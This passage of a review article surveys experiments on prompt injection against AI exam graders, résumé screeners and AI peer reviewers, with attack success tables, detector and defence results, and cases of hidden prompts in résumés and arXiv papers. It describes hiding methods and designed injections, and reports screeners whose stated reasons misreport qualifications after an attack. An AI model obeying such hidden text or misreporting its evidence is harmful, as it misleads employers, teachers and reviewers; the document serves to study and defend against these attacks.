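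The study did not involve manipulation by students. But if a few sentences from the operator can change marks this much, an attack success rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence about a product that uses another prompt. The result is also a reason to test every new warning on honest answers. Habibullah and colleagues traced the damage to two sentences about withholding credit, not to the stern tone. Further training on about 3,900 marked answers nearly removed the problem in five small models. Li and colleagues tested only defences that need no training, so a provider that trains its own grader might get better results.

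These researchers tested only models that are older or smaller than the best available in December 2026, and there appears to be no published test of graders built on the models released that autumn. Newer models may well resist direct orders better, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 already did, but they may still be vulnerable to other attacks, as Sonnet 4.6 was to forged examples. In April 2026, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues likewise found in *Prompting Science Report 5* that the risk depends on both the model and the design of the injection.

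Li and colleagues passed the manipulated text straight to the model, so their results don't show whether a product would extract white text from a PDF or discard it. They also didn't test padding that gives no instructions. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) cites earlier research in which stock phrases such as "on the other hand", or passages unrelated to the question, had an outsized effect on automated scores.

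None of these attack tests included a teacher who checked the marks. Karjus and colleagues are optimistic about such checks, while Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) warn in *When AI Is Fooled* that manipulation can easily get past a teacher's oversight. Both could be right, depending on whether the teacher reads the answers or only the marks. The model is unlikely to warn a teacher who reads only the marks. Wanjura and colleagues found that even models that resisted an injection almost never reported it.

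## Experiments on manipulating hiring screeners

Unlike the grader experiments, research on screeners includes a large-scale count of how often people try to manipulate a real system. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruiting software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden text that looked like an attempt to influence an AI system. They flagged 1.19% of the 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs, which dated from July 2024 to November 2025. They flagged 0.91% of the other 113,405, which came from several employers' applicant tracking systems, which store and sort applications, and went back to July 2019.

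Hidden skills, experience and other data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the first group and 95.7% in the second. The remaining résumés, roughly 140 or about one in 1,400 overall, contained hidden instructions. In their coverage of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), written for Duke University, and *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) missed this distinction and reported that 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions, which is more than ten times too high.

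In 2025, two companies gave the New York Times their own figures on hidden text in résumés, which Entrepreneur repeats. The hiring platform Greenhouse found white text in 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of that year. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, reported hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. ManpowerGroup may attract different applicants or count differently. Harmless formatting leftovers probably don't explain the difference, because the researchers' software flagged possible hidden text in only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés.

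### How the detectors work

The cheaper of the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built checks the text's appearance. It sends GPT-5 only passages that are in type smaller than about 4 points, nearly match their background, or leave almost no mark when the page is rendered. This takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

The other check compares page images with the extracted text. It can catch hiding methods that these rules don't cover, but it takes about 25 seconds, costs 134 times as much, and timed out on some very long résumés.

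Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés from the matching product, and the researchers checked samples by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Appearance detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The 86.1% precision of the appearance detector, the share of its flags that were correct, comes from weighting these samples by the size of each group:

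(517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) / 793 = 0.861

The image comparison reached 92.7% by the same method. An employer could be nearly certain by acting only on résumés that both detectors flag, but would miss many real cases.

The researchers used the appearance detector for the full count and call the resulting 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some hidden text. But the count also includes false alarms, and removing 14% of the flags would lower it to about 0.9%. The number of missed cases is much less certain. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but up to about 3% of unflagged résumés could still contain it. Three percent of 61,151 is more than 1,800 résumés, over twice as many as the appearance detector flagged. The true share could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

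General-purpose guard models did badly on the same material. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, PromptGuard found five and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged nearly every honest résumé. The comparison favors the new detectors because both had already caught the 100 manipulated résumés used in the test. Still, it shows that a filter for suspicious wording can do little when most of the hidden text is an ordinary list of skills.

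### Whether manipulation is becoming more common

Hidden injections rose and then fell in Zhang and colleagues' data, although they write in their abstract that these have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. Among résumés from tracking systems, the share with hidden injections stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to around 1.0% in late 2025.

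The abstract is right about the number of manipulated applications, at least for the matching product, where total applications grew faster than the share of manipulated ones fell. But it is misleading about how likely any one applicant is to attempt manipulation. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the decline, but they tested neither explanation.

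Manipulation occurred among many kinds of applicants. Technology workers accounted for the most cases because they sent the most résumés, and their rate was near the average. The rate was somewhat above average for entry-level and executive applicants and well below average for people with doctorates, though the figure for doctorates is based on only 12 flagged résumés. These differences are too small to help an employer decide whom to suspect.

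None of this shows whether hidden text works, because the résumé data did not include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live screeners, to avoid harming applicants.

### Ten applicants competing for the same places

In their June 2026 ranking experiments with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, Baxi and colleagues measured how many places a résumé gained from an added sentence. The sentence either simply praised the candidate or ordered the model to rank the candidate first. Each pool contained ten invented résumés for an IT support job, all based on one template and presented in shuffled order. In some pools all ten applicants had five years' experience, while in others half had five years and half had ten.

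The table shows the average number of places gained when one applicant added the text, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Manipulated résumé | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
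| Mixed pool, five years' experience | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

If each of ten equal applicants takes a turn at manipulating the ranking, their average starting place is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain, from always finishing first, is 4.5 places. When DeepSeek ranked them, a single sentence of praise raised them by about 4.2 places on average.

In the mixed pool, the less experienced applicants start in eighth place on average if the model ranks everyone by experience, and higher if it does not. A gain of 6.5 places moves their average to 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones, which understates the effect of an instruction given to DeepSeek.

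They also conclude that manipulation works less well when applicants differ in quality. The average gain from praise on DeepSeek did fall, from 4.2 places in the equal pool to 2.2 in the mixed one, but the average gain from an order did not. Experienced applicants gained fewer places from an order mainly because they had fewer left to gain.

Praise on GPT-4o-mini had a reported success rate of 7.4% and an average gain of 0.638 places. For both figures to be right, each successful résumé would have had to climb more than eight places, which is implausible in a pool of ten, so at least one of the figures deserves caution.

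### Why the advantage disappears when everyone does it

The researchers next added the same text to several résumés in a pool at once. In pools of equal applicants screened by DeepSeek, the text helped less with each additional applicant who used it, and its success rate approached zero once about eight in ten did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern when the text gave orders, but it had already barely responded to praise.

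The fixed number of places in a ranking explains much of this. Suppose that *k* of *N* equal applicants add the text and the screener places all of them above the rest. Their average place is then (*k* + 1)/2, compared with (*N* + 1)/2 before, and the average gain is:

(N + 1)/2 − (k + 1)/2 = (N − k)/2

In a pool of ten applicants, one who manipulates the screener alone gains 4.5 places on average. The average gain falls to 2.5 places when five applicants do it, one place when eight do, and zero when all ten do, because they are then competing only with one another.

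The formula still gives eight manipulators a gain of one place each, but the measured gains fell faster than that. Baxi and colleagues add that a sentence no longer distinguishes applicants once most résumés contain it, and DeepSeek apparently gave it less weight as it became common. This helped the honest applicants, because the two in a pool with eight manipulators would each have lost four places if the model had kept favouring the sentence.

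Most real applicant pools contain few or no manipulated résumés. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a random pool of ten has about a 10% chance of including one and less than a 1% chance of including two. In the experiment, manipulation helped most when only one applicant did it. A provider that tested a screener only with pools full of manipulated résumés could therefore miss most of the problem.

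The experiment covered one job, two short sentences and two models that are now old. The applicants differed only in years of experience, whereas real résumés also differ in skills, style and employers. Those differences could make a sentence of praise matter less, or more if the model would otherwise rate two applicants about equally.

### Four kinds of hidden text

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) used real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from 14 fields. Nine models, three of them at two settings each, sorted candidates into "not a match", "potential match" and "strong match". An attack succeeded if it moved a candidate up at least one class. The main evaluation used 150 randomly chosen job-candidate pairs.

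The researchers tested four attacks: a direct instruction, and invisible text containing keywords from the job advertisement, an invented job, or notes claiming that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They tried each attack in four positions, for 16 combinations. The positions were the start and end of the profile's "About" section, a field such as the candidate's name or location, and the end of the résumé. The table shows attack success rates without a defence, averaged over the four positions, for seven of the 12 settings.

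| Screener | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 83% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 9% | 27% | 49% |

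Claims about relaxed requirements usually worked best and keywords worst. But the notes making those claims also repeated their message many times and told the model to class everyone as a strong match, so they mixed false context with instructions. Their success may be due as much to repetition as to the claim itself.

Manipulation of GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time with minimal reasoning and about 21% with high reasoning. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training made the GPT-5 models so vulnerable. The amount of reasoning probably matters more, because both settings use the same trained model. An employer who uses the fastest, cheapest setting to screen thousands of résumés could be using the one that is easiest to manipulate.

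The evidence on position is less consistent. The researchers say in their discussion that the end of the résumé is consistently the most effective place, but their results show it was most effective in four of the 12 settings, while fields such as the name or location were most effective in six. A provider needs to test both, especially if its software copies those fields into the prompt unchecked.

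Comparing models by these rates can also mislead. A candidate already in the top class cannot move up, so a lenient screener can look resistant because it puts many candidates there without any manipulation. In a comparison of three models on 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model classed 34% of candidates as strong matches without any attack, while Gemini classed 1% as strong matches. If the same shares held in the attack tests, at most 66% of candidates could have moved up on DeepSeek, compared with 99% on Gemini.

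The three models put a candidate in the same class only 21% of the time. Human annotators with hiring experience did little better, with all three agreeing on 20 of 61 pairs. In 19 of those 20 they agreed that the candidate was unsuitable, so these pairs give the clearest measure of harm, though the sample is very small. The models classed these unsuitable candidates as potential or strong matches about 5% of the time without manipulation and, averaged over all models and attacks, 42% of the time with it.

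### What the defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. One was a line in the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who tries to cheat. The other was additional training on 10,000 general conversations with unrelated instructions inserted. The model learned to point out the inserted instructions and not follow them. The training examples contained no résumés, so this defence depends on the model applying the same skill to them.

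Averaged over the four positions, the defences reduced attack success but also caused the screener to accept fewer honest candidates:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Warning about cheating | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Additional training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The figures probably describe Qwen3 8B, a small open model whose acceptance rate in the three-model comparison was also 46.2%. The warning had almost no effect on the claims about relaxed requirements, which still succeeded 81% of the time. With both defences, they succeeded 41% of the time.

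The researchers report that using both defences raised false rejections by 19.4 percentage points, and give the result a "utility score" of 80.6%. Out of 100 honest candidates, the screener accepted 46 without the defences and only 27 with them, so about four in ten of those who would have gone forward were rejected. Some of them may have been poor matches, given how little the human annotators agreed, but none had hidden anything, and a warning about cheats is no reason to reject them.

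Results varied widely between models here too. At the end of the résumé, the warning cut average attack success on GPT-4o Mini from 50.5% to 2.1%, but the rate for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was still 47.1%.

### Separating the résumé from the instructions

Unlike a warning about cheating, channel separation doesn't require the model to judge the applicant's intentions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested channel separation in November 2026 on four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The project mainly checked how well the models judged qualifications, using 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, and included separate tests of manipulation.

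Some of the embedded text claimed that a manager had already chosen the candidate. Some claimed that someone in authority had waived a requirement, and some asked the model to accept related experience as good enough. The researchers placed it at the top, middle or end of the résumé and compared an unprotected prompt with four versions of channel separation:

- a warning that the résumé is untrusted data and never a source of instructions;
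- the warning, with markers at the start and end of the résumé;
- the warning, with a special character in place of every space in the résumé, a technique called datamarking;
- the warning, with the whole résumé in an encoded form that the model has to decode.

In a long résumé, a hidden sentence may sit hundreds of words from the markers that show where the applicant's text starts and ends. Datamarking is meant to solve this problem by marking every word as coming from the applicant.

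Roy and colleagues report in their introduction that separation reduced compliance with requests in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. Results varied by model. Three of the four models often complied when the prompt had no protection. A warning combined with datamarking sharply reduced compliance on MiniMax and DeepSeek, and the warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS. Nemotron kept complying even with datamarking.

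The 96% cannot be an average over the four models. Even if three of them had complied every time, the fourth would have needed a rate of about 84%, and the researchers name only three as complying frequently. The drop to below 6% cannot describe all four under datamarking either, because Nemotron's result doesn't fit it. The headline figures therefore most likely describe the models or settings in which the defence worked well. A provider using Nemotron would learn more from Nemotron's own result.

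GPT-OSS-120B was also tested in the December 2025 study, where a warning about cheating was far less effective. Hidden claims about relaxed requirements still succeeded at least 53% of the time. The wording may explain part of the difference, since this warning told the model to punish cheats, while the other told it to treat the résumé purely as evidence. The attacks, prompts and measures of success also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does show that knowing which model a screener uses is little help in predicting how well the screener will resist manipulation.

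A screener must also accept some changes to its rules, because an employer may allow a senior manager to waive a requirement. A defence that blocked every such request would make the product less useful. Roy and colleagues had the software state who was making a request and what that person could authorise. The models obeyed an unauthorised user 65% of the time without permission rules, and about 1% of the time with permission rules and datamarking, while still following most authorised requests.

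### When the stated reasons are wrong too

Recruiters might try to catch manipulation by reading the explanations that screeners often give for their decisions. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted, including attacks by the employer's own staff. The decision changed in 93 cases, and in all 93 the model's stated reasons had new faults. Sometimes the model recorded a missing qualification as present, and sometimes it gave a decision that contradicted its unchanged assessment of the qualifications.

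The perfect score is not very surprising, because the applicant's qualifications had not changed and the rule was to shortlist only people who met every mandatory requirement. A model that switched from rejection to shortlisting therefore had to misreport the evidence, contradict itself or cite an exception that nobody had authorised. The more useful result is that only eight of the 2,098 cases in which the decision stayed the same had new faults, so a check that compared the stated reasons with the résumé could catch successful attacks with few false alarms.

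A recruiter who reads only the model's explanation doesn't get this protection. If the model writes that an applicant has three years of SQL experience, the recruiter can't tell whether that is true without checking the résumé.

Comparing résumés also introduces an error unrelated to manipulation. When the researchers showed the models two résumés at a time, all four chose the stronger candidate more often if that résumé came second. If a test always placed the manipulated résumé last, evaluators could mistake this order effect for the effect of the hidden text. Shuffling the order, as Baxi and colleagues did, prevents this.

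### ResumeShield and its simulated screener

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), an independent researcher's open-source defence and benchmark, makes the strongest claim for channel separation but has the weakest test. It reports that attacks succeeded every time on an unprotected screener and never on a protected one. The benchmark has 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contain an injected instruction. Half of those instructions use well-known phrases, and the other half use paraphrases meant to get past the filter.

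The screener is a short program, not a language model. It follows any instruction it recognises outside the markers around the résumé and none inside them, so putting the résumé between markers was certain to reduce attack success to zero. The result confirms that the software puts the text in the right place, but it cannot show how a real model would treat text there. Nemotron, for example, kept following instructions inside the markers.

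Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the markers only partly. He maintains, however, that separation should still work better than filtering, which on its own left 16.7% of the attacks effective. But this ranking depends on the same assumption. In Li and colleagues' experiments with real graders, the guard model PIGuard, a kind of filter, stopped far more attacks than warnings and markers did.

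The benchmark's detector is more informative because it works without the simulated screener. It caught 68 of the 72 injected documents and flagged none of the 32 clean ones. The four it missed all contained paraphrased instructions in plain, visible text. Barach describes a concealment dilemma for applicants. Leaving the instruction visible avoids a search for hidden text, but a recruiter who opens the file will then see the instruction and know who wrote it.

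This constrains applicants if somebody opens the file. It constrains data injection less, because a false skill in plain view looks like any other skill. The corpus also consists of plain text and web-page files, while Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in PDFs, which offer more places to hide it. The corpus has only 32 clean documents, so a false alarm rate of several percent could easily have gone unnoticed. Barach recommends sending flagged documents to human review rather than rejecting them automatically.

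### Applicants hide keywords, but researchers test instructions

Researchers have mostly tested the kind of manipulation that applicants use least. Baxi and colleagues tested praise and a command. Barach tested only text meant to change the screener's task or standards, as did Roy and colleagues. Among recent experiments, only Mu and colleagues' included hidden keywords, which were the least successful attack on most models.

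That result may understate the effect keywords can have, because the model received a strong hint that someone was cheating. The researchers left in the web-page code that made the words invisible and labelled some of the words as hidden. A real screener would usually receive the same skill keywords from a PDF with no such hint.

The three broad classes could also miss small gains. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, adding three preferred qualifications to a résumé raised the score out of 100 that GPT-OSS-120B gave it for all 14 jobs, but didn't make the model more likely to shortlist the candidate for any of them. A hidden skill could likewise lift someone several places in a ranking without moving them from "potential match" to "strong match".

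The same data suggest which keywords would help an applicant most. For a software engineering job, adding evidence of a preferred skill such as Docker raised GPT-OSS's score by less than two points, while removing evidence of a required skill, SQL, lowered it by nearly 20. These were visible changes to the description of someone's work, and a bare list of keywords might count for less. But if a screener treats such a list the same way, applicants gain little by adding hidden keywords for preferred skills they have, and a great deal by adding them for a required skill they lack.

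Older screeners that compare vectors are more directly vulnerable. *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings* (2021) found that adding influential keywords significantly improved the rank of most résumés, even when the attacker had no access to the system's internal workings. Fortune reported that Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, an executive at ManpowerGroup, told the Washington Post that white-font keywords work but might account for only 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one. No published experiment appears to have checked his estimate on a commercial screener.

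The difference between keywords and instructions also affects which defence to choose. Channel separation tells the model to treat the résumé as evidence about the candidate, which is what someone who hides a false skill in it wants. Even if markers, warnings and datamarking all work perfectly, the false skill can still count towards the score. To remove it, a provider has to compare the extracted text with the visible page before sending anything to the model.

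## Experiments on manipulating AI peer reviewers

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei Asia found instructions to AI reviewers hidden in 17 arXiv preprints, most of them in computer science. Its article *'Positive review only'* (2025) traced the lead authors to 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Lin's search found 18 papers. A separate search by the journal Nature also found 18, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

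The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. A KAIST professor called the prompt in one paper inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the prompts and would draw up guidelines. Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University in Canada, who co-authored two of the papers, said a colleague had added the prompts without telling him, according to The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*. A Waseda professor defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules.

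The kind of neutral instruction Lin suggests would have made a better trap than a demand for praise, because a glowing review could also come from a human. The organisers of ICML 2025 rejected the defence in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. They compared hiding a request for praise to offering a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

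According to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review*, some authors seem to have copied their prompts from a November 2024 social media post. In the post, Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, compared ChatGPT's reviews of a paper with and without an added line. Few of those who copied the line are likely to have run such an informal paired test themselves.

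Nobody knows how common the practice is. Lin searched public preprints for particular English phrases, so the search would have missed prompts that were worded differently or removed before the papers were posted. The same searches on four other preprint servers found nothing.

Lin also cites a 98.6% success rate as evidence that hidden instructions work. The figure appears to come instead from research on markers that conference organisers can plant to catch AI-written reviews. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, reports that one type of marker appeared in 98.6% of the AI reviews tested. A model that follows an instruction to add an odd citation will not necessarily follow one to raise a score.

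### When scores are already near the top

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, September 2025) measured how text added to a paper affects its review scores. Ten models reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each paper came with no added text, a sentence praising it and asking for high scores, or a sentence criticising it and asking for low scores. The table shows the share of ratings that favoured acceptance, even narrowly, which was 43% for human reviewers. "Invalid" ratings are values that the conference's form does not allow.

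| Model | No injection | Favourable sentence | Hostile sentence | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
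| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Keuper's abstract reports acceptance rates above 95% "in many models" without any prompt injection, but the results show this for only two of the ten models. Seven of the ten were still more generous than the human reviewers, even though the prompt stated that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers.

The high acceptance rates limit how much manipulation can raise them. If a model already accepts a share *p* of papers, the gain can be at most 1 − *p*. The favourable sentence raised acceptance to 100% for both GPT-5-mini, from 54%, and Mistral Medium, from 99%. The hostile sentence cut Mistral Medium's acceptance from 99% to zero, so its one-point gain reflects this limit rather than resistance to manipulation.

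The same ceiling affects graders, since an answer worth 19 marks out of 20 can gain only one. A paired test therefore needs many weak submissions. Adding a sentence meant to lower the score also helps check whether a model that gives high scores is really resistant to manipulation. Acceptance rates miss some gains too, because a paper that rises from a borderline 6 to a 10 counts as accepted both times.

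Neither sentence had much effect on the three models at the bottom of the table. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions poorly are harder to manipulate with instructions, as *GradingAttack* found among graders. But most of the three models' ratings were invalid, and Keuper doesn't explain how the totals account for invalid ratings. Flash-Lite could reach 98% acceptance with 56% invalid ratings only if the calculation left those out or counted some of them as favourable.

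### Copied prompts and designed prompts

Keuper wrote new sentences and put them directly in front of the paper's text. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, had tested the real arXiv prompts a month earlier. They hid each of the five wordings in two rejected papers and uploaded the PDFs to GPT-4o by hand, as a hurried human reviewer might. They asked for a review in four different ways, repeating each ten times, and found that the prompts had no measurable effect (p = 0.83).

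Two prompts the researchers designed themselves worked much better. They imitated the formatting that marks a user's request, so the model would treat them as the human reviewer's wishes, and they did not contradict the request for a review. Across 26 papers that ICLR had rejected, one prompt raised GPT-4o's average score from 7.93 to 9.79 out of 10, and the other raised it to 9.01. In smaller tests on two papers, the first prompt raised the average from 6.40 to 9.39 on OpenAI's o3, but only from 7.23 to 7.78 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

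The researchers chose rejected papers to leave room for scores to rise, but GPT-4o gave these papers nearly 8 out of 10. The stronger prompt gained 1.86 of the 2.07 points available. To leave more room, a test needs papers that the model scores low, which may not be the ones that humans rejected.

Collu and colleagues conclude from two papers and one model that the arXiv prompts did not meaningfully affect peer review. That is too little evidence, especially since the model's scores for both papers started at about 8. No one knows which chatbots the human reviewers of the original papers used, either. Keuper found that ChatGPT's website read white text in a PDF while Gemini's did not, although Collu and colleagues had found that Gemini could read the white text in their PDFs.

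Li, Xiong and colleagues, who did not run the grader tests, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026), using 12 models and 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Their instruction closely resembled the most common arXiv prompt. They hid it with an altered font, so that readers see harmless words, such as a copyright notice, while software extracts the instruction. They measured the effect only on papers that the same model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the injection.

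On those papers, the instruction raised 76% of Gemini 3 Flash's scores and lifted 71% to at least 8. The figures were 68% and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, but only 9.5% and 1.8% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised between 9% and 13% of its scores, depending on the conference. GPT-4o-mini raised 96% of its low scores for NeurIPS 2022 papers but 26% for ICLR 2025 papers, so a wording that fails on two papers may still work on many others.

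The drawback of choosing papers by their low scores is that each model is tested on a different set of papers. At every venue, GPT-5.4 gave at least 88% of the papers a score below 8, while Llama 3.3 did so for at most 7%. Llama's apparent 100% success rate at two of the venues is based on about 20 papers at one and ten at the other.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* also reports that injections softened the written criticism, even where scores barely moved. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 39% of reviews contained fewer negative points after the injection. This is weak evidence, because any change to the text would reduce the number of criticisms in some reviews, and the researchers didn't test a harmless hidden sentence to measure how often that happens. Softer criticism matters for conferences such as the AAAI's, whose AI reviews carry no score and can influence a decision only through their wording.

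### Four review systems and 50 rejected papers

A review system may divide a paper among several models or combine several reviews, and its design can affect the result. Teo, Yamada and colleagues compared four such systems in *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026). Their benchmark mainly measures whether a system finds contradictions planted in a paper, but they also added manipulative text, hidden from human readers, after the conclusions of 50 rejected papers. Another model, GPT-4.1, inferred a score from the wording of each review.

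| System | Its own score, before and after | Score inferred from the review, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MLR, the researchers' own system | 6.44 → 6.70 | 7.30 → 8.00 |
| AI Reviewer | 6.68 → 8.00 | 7.16 → 7.88 |
| AgentReview | 5.68 → 6.11 | 5.51 → 7.19 |
| LLM-Review | gives no score | 6.88 → 9.30 |

MLR had the smallest average score rise, but this makes it look more resistant than it was. It detected the manipulation in eight of the 50 papers and usually flagged it as a serious ethical violation. If those eight papers lost three points each, the other 42 must have gained nearly 0.9 points on average to produce the overall rise of 0.26. Because a few large score drops can mask many successful attacks in an average, providers should report the attack success rate as well as the average score gain.

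AgentReview's own scores also obscured the effect. They nearly always fell between 4 and 6, so they hardly changed even when the text of its reviews became much more favourable.

Teo and colleagues attribute MLR's detections partly to its careful reading and partly to its input. MLR used Claude Sonnet 4, which received each page as both text and an image, and the added words were missing from the image. Careful reading evidently helped only a little. With four reviews per paper, MLR found more than 70% of the most serious planted contradictions but detected only 16% of the manipulations. The other systems used OpenAI models, so the test cannot separate the effect of MLR's design from that of its model. All these models are older than the best available in December 2026.

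### Higher scores without hidden text

Comparing the page with the extracted text catches most hidden instructions, but authors can also raise scores by changing the visible text. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly rewrote each paper's presentation in response to AI reviews, without changing its methods, data or results. The rewriting succeeded 75.1% of the time and added an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. Changes to the discussion and to the account of earlier research helped most.

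A single rewrite by a language model can raise the score an AI reviewer gives a paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls this "paper laundering" and says it breaks no current conference policy, since authors may use AI to improve their writing. Some of the gain may be deserved, because a clearer paper is easier to assess. But Dycke and Gurevych, whose study is also in Wang and colleagues' survey, found that AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between edits that broke a paper's argument and edits that left it sound. Such a reviewer rewards the writing without checking the science, and filtering out hidden text does not fix this.

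Attackers can also manipulate a paper's figures. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) found that small changes to images could inflate scores, though this required access to the model's internal calculations. Hidden text required no such access and succeeded up to 80% of the time against commercial models. The researchers' detector, which compares passages with known injections, produced no false alarms in their tests.

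### Bans, screening and rejected papers

ICML's 2025 statement classed hidden requests for favourable reviews as scientific misconduct, and ICLR and the statistics conference AISTATS adopted similar rules for 2026. ICML went further in 2026 and made prompt injection punishable by "cascading" desk rejections, which can extend beyond the offending paper. (A desk rejection ends a submission's chances without a full review.)

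Some organisers also began to screen files. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected because of a hidden prompt. The conference had no explicit rule against such prompts at the time, and the author learned only from the rejection that it considered them misconduct. Such screening is technically feasible. PhantomLint, a tool that compares a file's text with what is visible on the page, produced very few false alarms when its developer ran it on more than 3,000 documents, including all the ICML 2025 papers (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *ChatGPT*).

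Publishers' rules have focused on human reviewers. Elsevier bans them from using AI, while Springer Nature and Wiley allow limited use if reviewers disclose it. Lin reports that 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. But more than half of researchers in a Nature survey said they used AI in peer review, often against guidance.

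The AI Act probably doesn't cover conference reviewing, so each of these rules binds people only through the venue's own policy, and the same conduct can break the rules at one conference but not at another. Schools and employers also need their own rules to bind the people they assess, even where the Act applies, because its duties fall on providers and deployers, not on students or applicants. A school that wants to penalise a hidden instruction needs a rule against it before the exam. The rejected author's conference had no such rule in place beforehand.

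### When the organisers hide the text

Hidden text can also help conferences block or detect AI-written reviews. Collu and colleagues tested two kinds. The first was designed to distract the model from reviewing the paper, and it worked every time on GPT-4o and 35% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second instructed the model to replace certain letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which anyone could later search for in a review. GPT-4o complied 78% of the time.

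ICML used a trap of the second kind in 2026, as its organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain. Human reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. The organisers then hid an instruction in every paper telling a model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs:

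170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰

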